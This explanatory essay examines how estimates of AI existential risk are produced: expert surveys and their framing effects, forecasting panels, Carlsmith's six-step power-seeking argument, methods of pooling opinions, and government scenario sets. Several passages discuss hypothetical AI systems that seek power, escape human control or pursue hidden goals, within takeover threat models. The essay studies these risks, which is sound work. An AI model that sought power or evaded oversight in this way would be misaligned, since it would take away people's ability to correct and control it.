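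Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main question about existential risk, assigned at random. The first asked how likely it was that advances in AI would one day cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The second version limited the question to the next hundred years and also had a median of 5%. The third asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the third version should have had a lower median than the first. The result suggests that naming a mechanism makes the outcome seem more likely.

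The median probability that respondents give to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, has been stable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reports a median of 5%. In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

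### What the wording does to the answer

A much larger framing effect may explain a 69-year gap in the 2023 wave. Respondents' estimates of when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a date of 2047, while other respondents' estimates of the same for every occupation gave 2116.

The gap is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Both questions included an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so a delay between invention and use would explain the gap only if respondents ignored that instruction, as some may have. Those who got the occupations question had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and named a job they expected to be among the last to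 be automated, which may have made full automation seem further off. Also, only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the tasks question, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The headline date of 2047 gives the two equal weight. Using only the first form would have given a date of about 2040, and using only the second about 2057.

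The researchers got the dates 2047 and 2116 by fitting a curve to each respondent's three points, averaging the curves and finding where the average crossed 50%, so neither date is a typical respondent's own answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Changes between waves are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the same distortions affect every wave. The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and even the form of the question that produces later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than both forms combined had given in 2022.

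Small probabilities are especially easy to distort. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million among those who saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X". People who rarely use probabilities may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI researchers have more practice with numbers than the public, but nobody has shown that their 5% estimate would stay the same after this change of format.

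### Who answers

One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate could be representative, since researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mentioned effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say this focus distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

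Grace answers the first objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have chosen whether to take part based on their views on extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Most importantly, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so people already worried about AI did not produce that result. Grace also responds to the suspicion that the survey is designed to please funders, saying that such work is easy to fund and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

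These replies refute the idea that activists swamped the survey, but they give less support to the exact median. If 60% of respondents gave 5% or more, the median for everyone invited would drop below 5% if fewer than 48% of nonrespondents would have said the same, which is not a large difference. It is much safer to claim that more than 5% of everyone invited would put the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents did so, depending on the question, so the claim holds even if no nonrespondent agreed. This is enough to refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, which is Grace's main use for the survey.

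Grace's best argument about the sample also raises a doubt about the answers. If people who have barely thought about the subject give the same number as those who have studied it, the number may reflect general unease about new technology more than knowledge of AI.

The selection of respondents can move a median much further than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but the main difference from the AI Impacts survey was probably who answered.

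### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people over time. The panellists include computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers. They explain their forecasts so that the institute can learn why they hold their views, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

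The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which together make a 35% chance of something close to transformative AI by 2040. Superforecasters gave the two levels a combined 31.5%. Both groups had raised their expectations in nine months, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

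In the same wave, the institute asked whether, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it does happen, a 50% chance of it happening by 2050. Multiplying the two figures gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

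Questions about what a panel will say are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Critics noticed that the experts had actually been asked what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. Someone who is certain that 23% will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it. The institute corrected the wording of its report.

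Later waves covered consequences. The ninth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. That threshold is far below extinction, so the answers are not comparable with the AI Impacts figures. The tenth covered benefits, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a forecast of a ten-year rise in life expectancy if progress is rapid.

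### People who work on existential risk

In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, surveyed people who were due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI as the cause, and some respondents had other causes in mind, such as nuclear war.

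They also differed over which outcomes would count. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another excluded any future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given quite different estimates.

Their dates for AGI were much earlier than those of the other groups.

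| Group | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
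| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of the job roles of 2025 | 2033 |

A less demanding definition is unlikely to explain the whole gap with LEAP, because the attendees' definition includes physical work, which several of them said had pushed their dates later. Selection probably explains a good part of it, since people who think AGI is far off, or that it will be harmless, seldom make a career of preventing disaster from it. One critic of the survey also said that the organisers had drawn mostly on one cluster of opinion within the field and had recommended reading from that cluster beforehand.

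Selection does not show that the attendees are wrong. If the arguments for high risk are good, the people who study them most closely will tend to accept them and work on the problem. People in the field would also tend to accept the arguments if they were bad, because those who found them persuasive would be the ones who joined. The survey would look the same in either case, so an outsider has to judge the arguments directly.

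The other groups have weaknesses too. Researchers who publish on AI know the technology, but Grace and colleagues warn that these researchers are not experts in forecasting or in the non-technical forces that shape AI. Superforecasters have shown that they can weigh evidence about the next year or two of world politics, but that is little evidence of how well they can forecast 2100. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that they underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. Employees of AI companies see unreleased systems, but they have money and reputation at stake. The public has no special knowledge of AI, though its answers may help predict how readily people will use or resist it.

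### Rewarding accuracy when nobody can wait for the answer

Prediction platforms let people revise their forecasts at any time, such as the day a new model comes out. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities, and the platform combines them and scores each user once the answer is known. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If that amount is $1, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Both systems give people a reason to correct a figure they think is wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved from about fifty years away to about five, counting from 2025.

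Traders' incentive to forecast accurately fades over long periods. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2100 if humanity has survived. At 4% interest, a dollar 74 years away is worth about 5.5 cents today, so a trader who puts the risk of extinction at 1% would pay 5.4 cents for the contract, and one who puts it at 20% would pay 4.4. Few traders will do serious research to gain about a cent per contract. A contract that pays out on extinction is worthless because no one would be alive to collect.

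Pessimists can get round this problem by taking the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people still live on the Earth's surface in 2030. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the deal favours him only if the chance of doom by then is above 35%. But such a bet works only if the pessimist can and will repay the money, and a small bet between two people is little evidence of what anyone else believes.

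In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed another answer, reciprocal scoring. The organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters and keep them apart. Members of each group predict the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest win, so the organisers can pay them within weeks. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard at finding the right answer do best by looking for it too. In an experiment on questions that soon had answers, forecasters under this rule were about as accurate as those scored against the actual outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used the method for its long-range questions.

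The rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group to say 3% has a better chance of winning the prize by answering 3%. Forecasters with unusual evidence therefore have to leave it out of their answers unless they think the other group has found it too. The experiment could not test how much this matters for AI, because it used questions on which people who do ordinary research reach similar answers. On existential risk, well-informed people still disagree widely after doing the research. The rule would also give both groups full marks if they made the same mistake.

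## Multiplying steps and averaging opinions into one risk estimate

Anyone who wants one figure for the risk from AI usually has to divide the path to catastrophe into steps, multiply the probabilities of those steps, and combine the answers of people who disagree. How they do this can change the result tenfold, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

### Six steps to 5%

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers only the danger that people lose control of AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. These systems outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. He defines an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically lowers the value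 of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
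| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought scenarios that skip a step would add another percentage point or two. He warned readers not to rely on the number. Low values for every step gave about 1%, high values gave about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%, without saying which of the six probabilities had changed. One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had thought the original 5% was far too confident, since it meant being 95% sure that no such disaster would happen by 2070.

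Because the steps multiply, the low ones matter most. Raising the last step from 95% to 100% adds only 0.3 percentage points to the total, while raising the third from 40% to 80% doubles it.

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities, and twelve did. Their totals ranged from 1 in 5 million (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI).

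### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but the odds on prediction markets were about 75%. Yudkowsky used the case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many steps and multiplies their probabilities until the event looks improbable.

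People avoid probabilities close to 100%, and multiplying steps compounds their caution. A forecaster who gives each of six steps a 95% probability gets a final estimate of 74%, but lowering each step to 80% out of modesty reduces it to 26%. A sceptic can also make the estimate as low as they like by listing more steps.

People also forget how much they would have learned by the time they reached a later step. Imagine a candidate who is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of surviving any particular stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The true chance of surviving all six is

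$$0.5 \times 0.9^6 + 0.5 \times 0.1^6 \approx 27\%$$

A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong, and has an 81% chance of passing the last two. Multiplying the stages' probabilities still works, but only if each one assumes that the candidate passed the earlier stages. Those probabilities are 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second and nearly 90% for each of the rest. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule seldom adjust their probabilities enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

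The third fault is leaving out other routes to the same outcome. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article, notes that Trump won so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. Carlsmith acknowledged that omitting other routes makes his own product a lower bound. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

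The answers to Carlsmith's six questions show signs of such faults. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65% and mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry. When a panel of superforecasters went through the same steps in 2023, their medians multiplied to 0.2%, but their median for the whole path was 1%. Part of the superforecasters' gap may be an artefact, since the product of six medians need not equal the median of the individual totals.

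### What the steps are good for

Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes too far. As a commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* pointed out, the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is true, and the mistakes come from treating optional steps as necessary and failing to update along the way. titotal adds that someone who ignored the many stages of a presidential campaign would have overrated earlier outsiders who briefly led the polls, such as Herman Cain.

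Jeff Kaufman, whose example Yudkowsky had singled out as "absolutely ridiculous", replied that he had avoided the errors. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work by listing about thirty ways it could fail. He had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and he had looked for other routes to success and found them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter was not fully convinced, because few people could trace how the steps affect one another through all thirty. For example, Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen well and stay frozen. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large, successful industry, which would also make revival more likely.

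Carlsmith foresaw most of these objections and tried the argument again with three steps instead of six. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The agreement with his six-step estimate is weak evidence, as he says, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also warned that using fewer steps, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. A direct guess can also be biased, and it gives critics no specific step to dispute.

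The reviews show the benefit of estimating each step separately. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the total risk at about 2%. Wallace saw only a 10% chance that anyone could build the relevant systems by 2070, but about a 17% chance of disaster if they could. The engineer gave 90% to that first step and only 10% to the fourth, because warning signs would probably lead people to prevent serious failures. Rapid progress in AI since then should have raised Wallace's total a great deal and the engineer's hardly at all, which nobody could have predicted from the totals alone.

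Thorstad's figure is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and two steps account for most of the difference. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the step about the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% to the step in which humanity loses power, while Carlsmith gave 40% to each. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's numbers for those two steps, his total would be 0.7%.

Splitting a question into steps still makes the answer less precise. If each of six steps is typically too high or too low by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 5.5. If all six errors are in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of 64. titotal is therefore not surprised that estimates of existential risk range over many orders of magnitude.

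### If safety needs many steps

The same arithmetic can make catastrophe look likely. If humanity survives only when six things all go right, and each has an 80% chance, then the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. If catastrophe instead required six steps with an 80% chance each, its chance would be 26%.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that avoiding ruin requires somebody to find a way of using AI that keeps the world safe, and a leading developer to have enough time to carry it out. Researchers also have to foresee every lethal technical problem, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones while under pressure to move fast.

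Critics can accuse pessimists about AI of the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist expects two dozen things to change between the AI systems people can still correct and the ones they cannot. The other character answers that 24 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would leave only a 29% chance of overall success, and that each step would need a 99.6% chance to bring the total to 90%. Someone could once have used the same reasoning to argue wrongly that no program would ever make pleasing pictures, because it would have to learn hands, birds, composition and colour. Programs can now make such pictures because those problems were not independent.

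Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, mainly through how competent people turn out to be, and that adding conditions cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged human competence. But he doubts that he has, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19. His high estimate therefore depends much more on this one judgement about competence than on the number of conditions.

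Lifland also objected that Carlsmith's question, whether AI systems will disempower humanity, leads people to picture one system or one company, when safety may require every developer to avoid the mistake. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys such systems, but he thought a broader focus on good outcomes would raise too many other questions.

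The best way to structure the argument depends on whether one failure is enough to doom humanity. If people can contain an AI system that escapes control, many things have to go wrong before humanity loses everything, and Carlsmith's sequence of steps is a natural fit. If the first serious failure is fatal, humanity survives only if many things go right. A commenter on Soares's post noticed that he had assumed a rogue AI would almost certainly win without listing this as a premise. Carlsmith addresses this question in his fifth step, where he gives humanity a 60% chance of avoiding the worst outcome even after a trillion dollars of damage.

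### Averaging people who disagree

The twelve reviewers' totals have a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%. Pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one number, can therefore change an estimate as much as the arguments do. Five invented forecasters who put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% make the comparison simple. The arithmetic mean of their answers is 17% and the median is 5%. A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so for $n$ forecasters with probabilities $p_i$ the pooled probability $p$ satisfies

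$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \frac{p_2}{1-p_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here the five odds multiply to about $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$, and the fifth root of that is 0.046, which corresponds to a probability of 4.4%. The rules also differ in how the result changes when one person's estimate becomes more extreme.

| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
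|---|---|---|---|
| Original five answers | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Highest answer rises from 60% to 95% | 24.2% | 5% | 7.1% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if the forecasters hold rival theories, exactly one is right, and each is equally likely to be right. The chance of catastrophe is then one-fifth of 0.1% plus one-fifth of 1%, and so on, which comes to 17%. The drawback is that the highest answers largely determine the result. The forecaster at 60% contributes 12 of those 17 points.

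The median protects against careless or exaggerated answers, since no single person can move it far. It does this by ignoring how far apart people are. If the two worried forecasters both moved to 99%, the median would stay at 5%, even though two of the five now thought catastrophe almost certain.

An argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it fits with Bayesian updating. Suppose all five see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe. Each person's odds rise tenfold, and so do the pooled odds, so the result is 31% whether the group pools before or after updating. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 17% gives 68%, while averaging the five updated answers gives 42%. The researcher Jaime Sevilla, who usually favours the geometric mean of odds, cites two large tests in which it beat the mean and the median. But he recommends the arithmetic mean for models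 with mutually exclusive assumptions. The geometric mean also fails when anyone answers 0%, because the pooled odds are then zero whatever the others answer.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, close to the figures for the five invented forecasters. Journalists could truthfully report either number as the researchers' average. Much of the disagreement about AI is between competing views of how it will develop, which favours the mean. But a respondent who writes 50% to mean "no idea" raises the mean as much as one with a carefully argued 50%, and the two are hard to distinguish in a survey. The median therefore describes a typical respondent better, while someone who has to act, and has no reason to trust one respondent over another, should start closer to the mean.

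### *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), a much-discussed essay, multiplied the probabilities of successive steps, pooled people's opinions, and reached a far lower risk estimate than its own survey respondents had given. Bates, who has a background in health economics, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted to test its views on AI. He put a version of Carlsmith's steps to 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions were about an existential catastrophe in which an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity, assuming that somebody invents AGI and with no deadline. Multiplying the respondents' average answers to the six steps gave 18.7%, while their direct estimates of the total averaged 23.2%.

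Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each run the computer picked one respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. They showed that the average number of civilisations in a set of estimates can be large even if there is a good chance that there are none.

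After 5,000 runs, the geometric mean of the odds gave a risk of 1.6%. Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more. Low results are common because the steps are multiplied, so a high probability at one step cannot make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth at 100% does not change the result. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

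Critics objected to the 1.6% headline figure. If each run describes a world we might live in, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean of the runs, which was about 9.6%. For example, if a world with a 20% risk and a world with a 0.1% risk are equally likely, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%, which is the figure a fair bet would use. The geometric mean of the odds would give 1.6% here as well, and someone who sold insurance at that price would expect to lose money. Bates replied that either average was defensible and that the essay's real subject was the distribution. The critics are right about the headline figure, because the geometric mean is the wrong way to combine the chances of a disaster across possible worlds, though it may be a good way to summarise the opinions of forecasters who share the same evidence.

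Another objection is that the method mixes different people's answers. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer instead picks one of the two people at random for each step, the average total drops to 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one of the optimist's answers. In Bates's data, keeping each respondent's six answers together raised the arithmetic mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric figure from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates agreed that correlation between the steps was the essay's biggest weakness but thought the main conclusion would still hold.

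The claim about living in a low-risk world doesn't depend on the geometric mean, since it only counts runs. It does assume that the spread of 42 people's opinions matches the spread of ways the world could be, which the survey can't establish. Bates's practical advice is easier to accept. A government that didn't know whether it faced a 20% risk or a 0.1% risk would gain a lot by finding out. Bates thought the most useful question to study was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, which is also the question Carlsmith and Soares disagree on.

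### How low a calculated risk can go

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for their point that an estimate of a very small risk should allow for a mistake in the argument behind it. If $X$ is the catastrophe, $A$ is the argument being sound and $P(X \mid A)$ is the probability that the expert calculated, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

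However small a risk the argument implies, a credible estimate of the total can't be lower than the second term, which is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is.

Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the risk of creating a substance that would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the study's roughly thirty steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The study did contain a flaw, because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody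 would be around to observe the alternative. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, and their estimate of the risk was even lower.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Even if the argument behind that figure had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw left only a 1 in a million chance of disaster, the risk would be $10^{-10}$, which is $10^{30}$ times higher.

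The same test applies to Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million for AI. If there is a 1% chance that his reasons are badly wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is at least 1 in 10,000. To keep his original figure with the same chance of error, he would have to put the risk given an error below 1 in 50,000. He could answer that his six probabilities already allow for mistakes, since they are personal credences and not outputs of a physical model, but he would then have to defend making such a small allowance.

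The same correction lowers very high estimates, such as a 99.99% chance of doom. In the middle of the range, Ord and colleagues expect it to make almost no difference, such as changing 10% to 10.001%. That holds for arguments as reliable as those in physics, but arguments about AI are much less secure. If Carlsmith's argument has a 30% chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk in that case could be anything from 0% to 20%, his 5% estimate becomes somewhere between 3.5% and 9.5%.

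Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but not dropping it is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also consider the chance that their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that safety reports should be taken at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

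The best way to lower the minimum risk estimate is to add arguments that do not fail together. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have trapped the ones already made by cosmic rays, yet both are still here. If that was also wrong, the survival of very dense stars would rule out black holes that could swallow the Earth quickly. A comparable case for AI might combine evidence that a system has safe aims with evidence that people could stop it if it did not. The evidence that people could stop it helps only if it would still hold for a system clever enough to have faked the evidence of safe aims.

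## Scenario analysis

A calculation like Carlsmith's produces a single number, which gives a government little idea of what it would face or when it would have to act. Scenarios supply that detail by describing particular ways the future could go. Planners usually write several and check how their plans would fare in each.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, began writing scenarios in the 1950s and borrowed the word from the film industry. He wanted officials to think through how a nuclear war might start, spread and end. No two nuclear powers had ever fought one, so there were no past cases to count.

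Pierre Wack began using the method at the oil company Shell around 1970. By his own later account, his first scenarios failed because they only put numbers on obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. He then tried to separate what was still open from what past events had already settled. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can be sure of a flood days before it arrives. Wack saw something similar in the oil market, where demand was growing fast but some exporting countries earned more than they could usefully spend and had little reason to keep raising production. In 1972 he warned Shell's managers to expect a sharp rise in prices, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. His warning is the method's most famous success, but people remember it because it worked, so it is weak evidence that scenarios usually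 help.

### Building a set

Planners list the forces that could shape the outcome. They pick the ones that matter most and are hardest to predict, combine different values of each, and write a story for every combination worth keeping. Then they check how well their plans would work in each story.

The simplest version of scenario analysis uses two forces with two values each. For AI, these could be the speed of progress and the difficulty of keeping AI systems under control.

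| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Work changes over decades, and developers fix faults as they appear | Systems keep misbehaving, but people notice while the systems are still weak |
| **Fast progress** | AI does what its owners want, and they gain enormous power within a few years | Developers automate AI research before anyone can check what the systems are aiming at |

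A government might compare three plans: regulating after harm occurs, testing models before release with the power to block them, and negotiating an international halt now.

| | Slow, easy | Slow, hard | Fast, easy | Fast, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate after harm | Works well | Works, at some cost | Too late to stop a few owners gaining power | Fails |
| Test before release | Small cost | Works well | Helps little, since the models behave as intended | Helps if the tests catch the problem in time |
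| Halt now | Gives up large benefits | Buys time that may not be needed | Prevents the upheaval but delays the benefits | Best chance, if countries comply |

No plan does best in every scenario. Scenario analysis is still useful because it helps planners find improvements, such as testing models now while drafting a treaty that governments could sign quickly if AI progress sped up.

The speed of AI progress and the difficulty of controlling AI have to be considered together. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, points out that someone might prefer slow progress if control is hard but fast progress if it is easy. A planner who rated each force separately would miss this. The scenario grid also makes the two forces look independent, although fast progress would make control harder by leaving researchers less time.

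Adding forces quickly produces too many combinations to examine. One study that Convergence Analysis reviewed used 14 forces, which gave more than 15 million combinations. Its researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers, which served as the scenarios. These scenarios summarise expert opinion, so they can be no more reliable than the experts.

Other teams cut the list by hand. CFG, a European think tank, began with 25 forces and kept nine, each of which either happens or does not. That gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations, which the team reduced to about ten types. It ruled out a large state-led race between the United States and China unless AI could already speed up AI research at least threefold. This judgement about two forces removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, but it is questionable because governments might start such a race when they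 expected automated research, before anyone had achieved it.

### Official scenarios without probabilities

People use the word "scenario" to mean one of a set of possible futures, a detailed forecast in story form, or the starting point of a war game. Most official publications on AI contain scenarios of the first kind.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, replaced a set of scenarios that the office had developed in 2023. For the earlier set, officials gave five uncertainties two extreme values each, which made 32 combinations. They eliminated the implausible ones, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. The new set also has five scenarios but uses six uncertainties, including how well people can control AI and how many jobs it replaces.

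| Scenario | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, and AI causes less disruption than people expected |
| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but freely available models nearly match the best, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work and displaces many office workers |
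| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and has hidden goals |

The office left new British policies out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against each future. It didn't say how likely each scenario was, so the inclusion of Take-Off means only that the British government wants departments to consider the possibility of AI with hidden goals by 2030, not that it expects this to happen.

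*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four scenarios that differ only in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It assigns them no probabilities and concludes that the evidence cannot exclude any of them.

Their evidence ended in October 2025. AI has since improved enough to rule out a plateau at that year's level, but progress could still stall at a higher level. The British set doesn't cover that case, because even its lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Departments that use only the British scenarios therefore won't test their policies against a real plateau.

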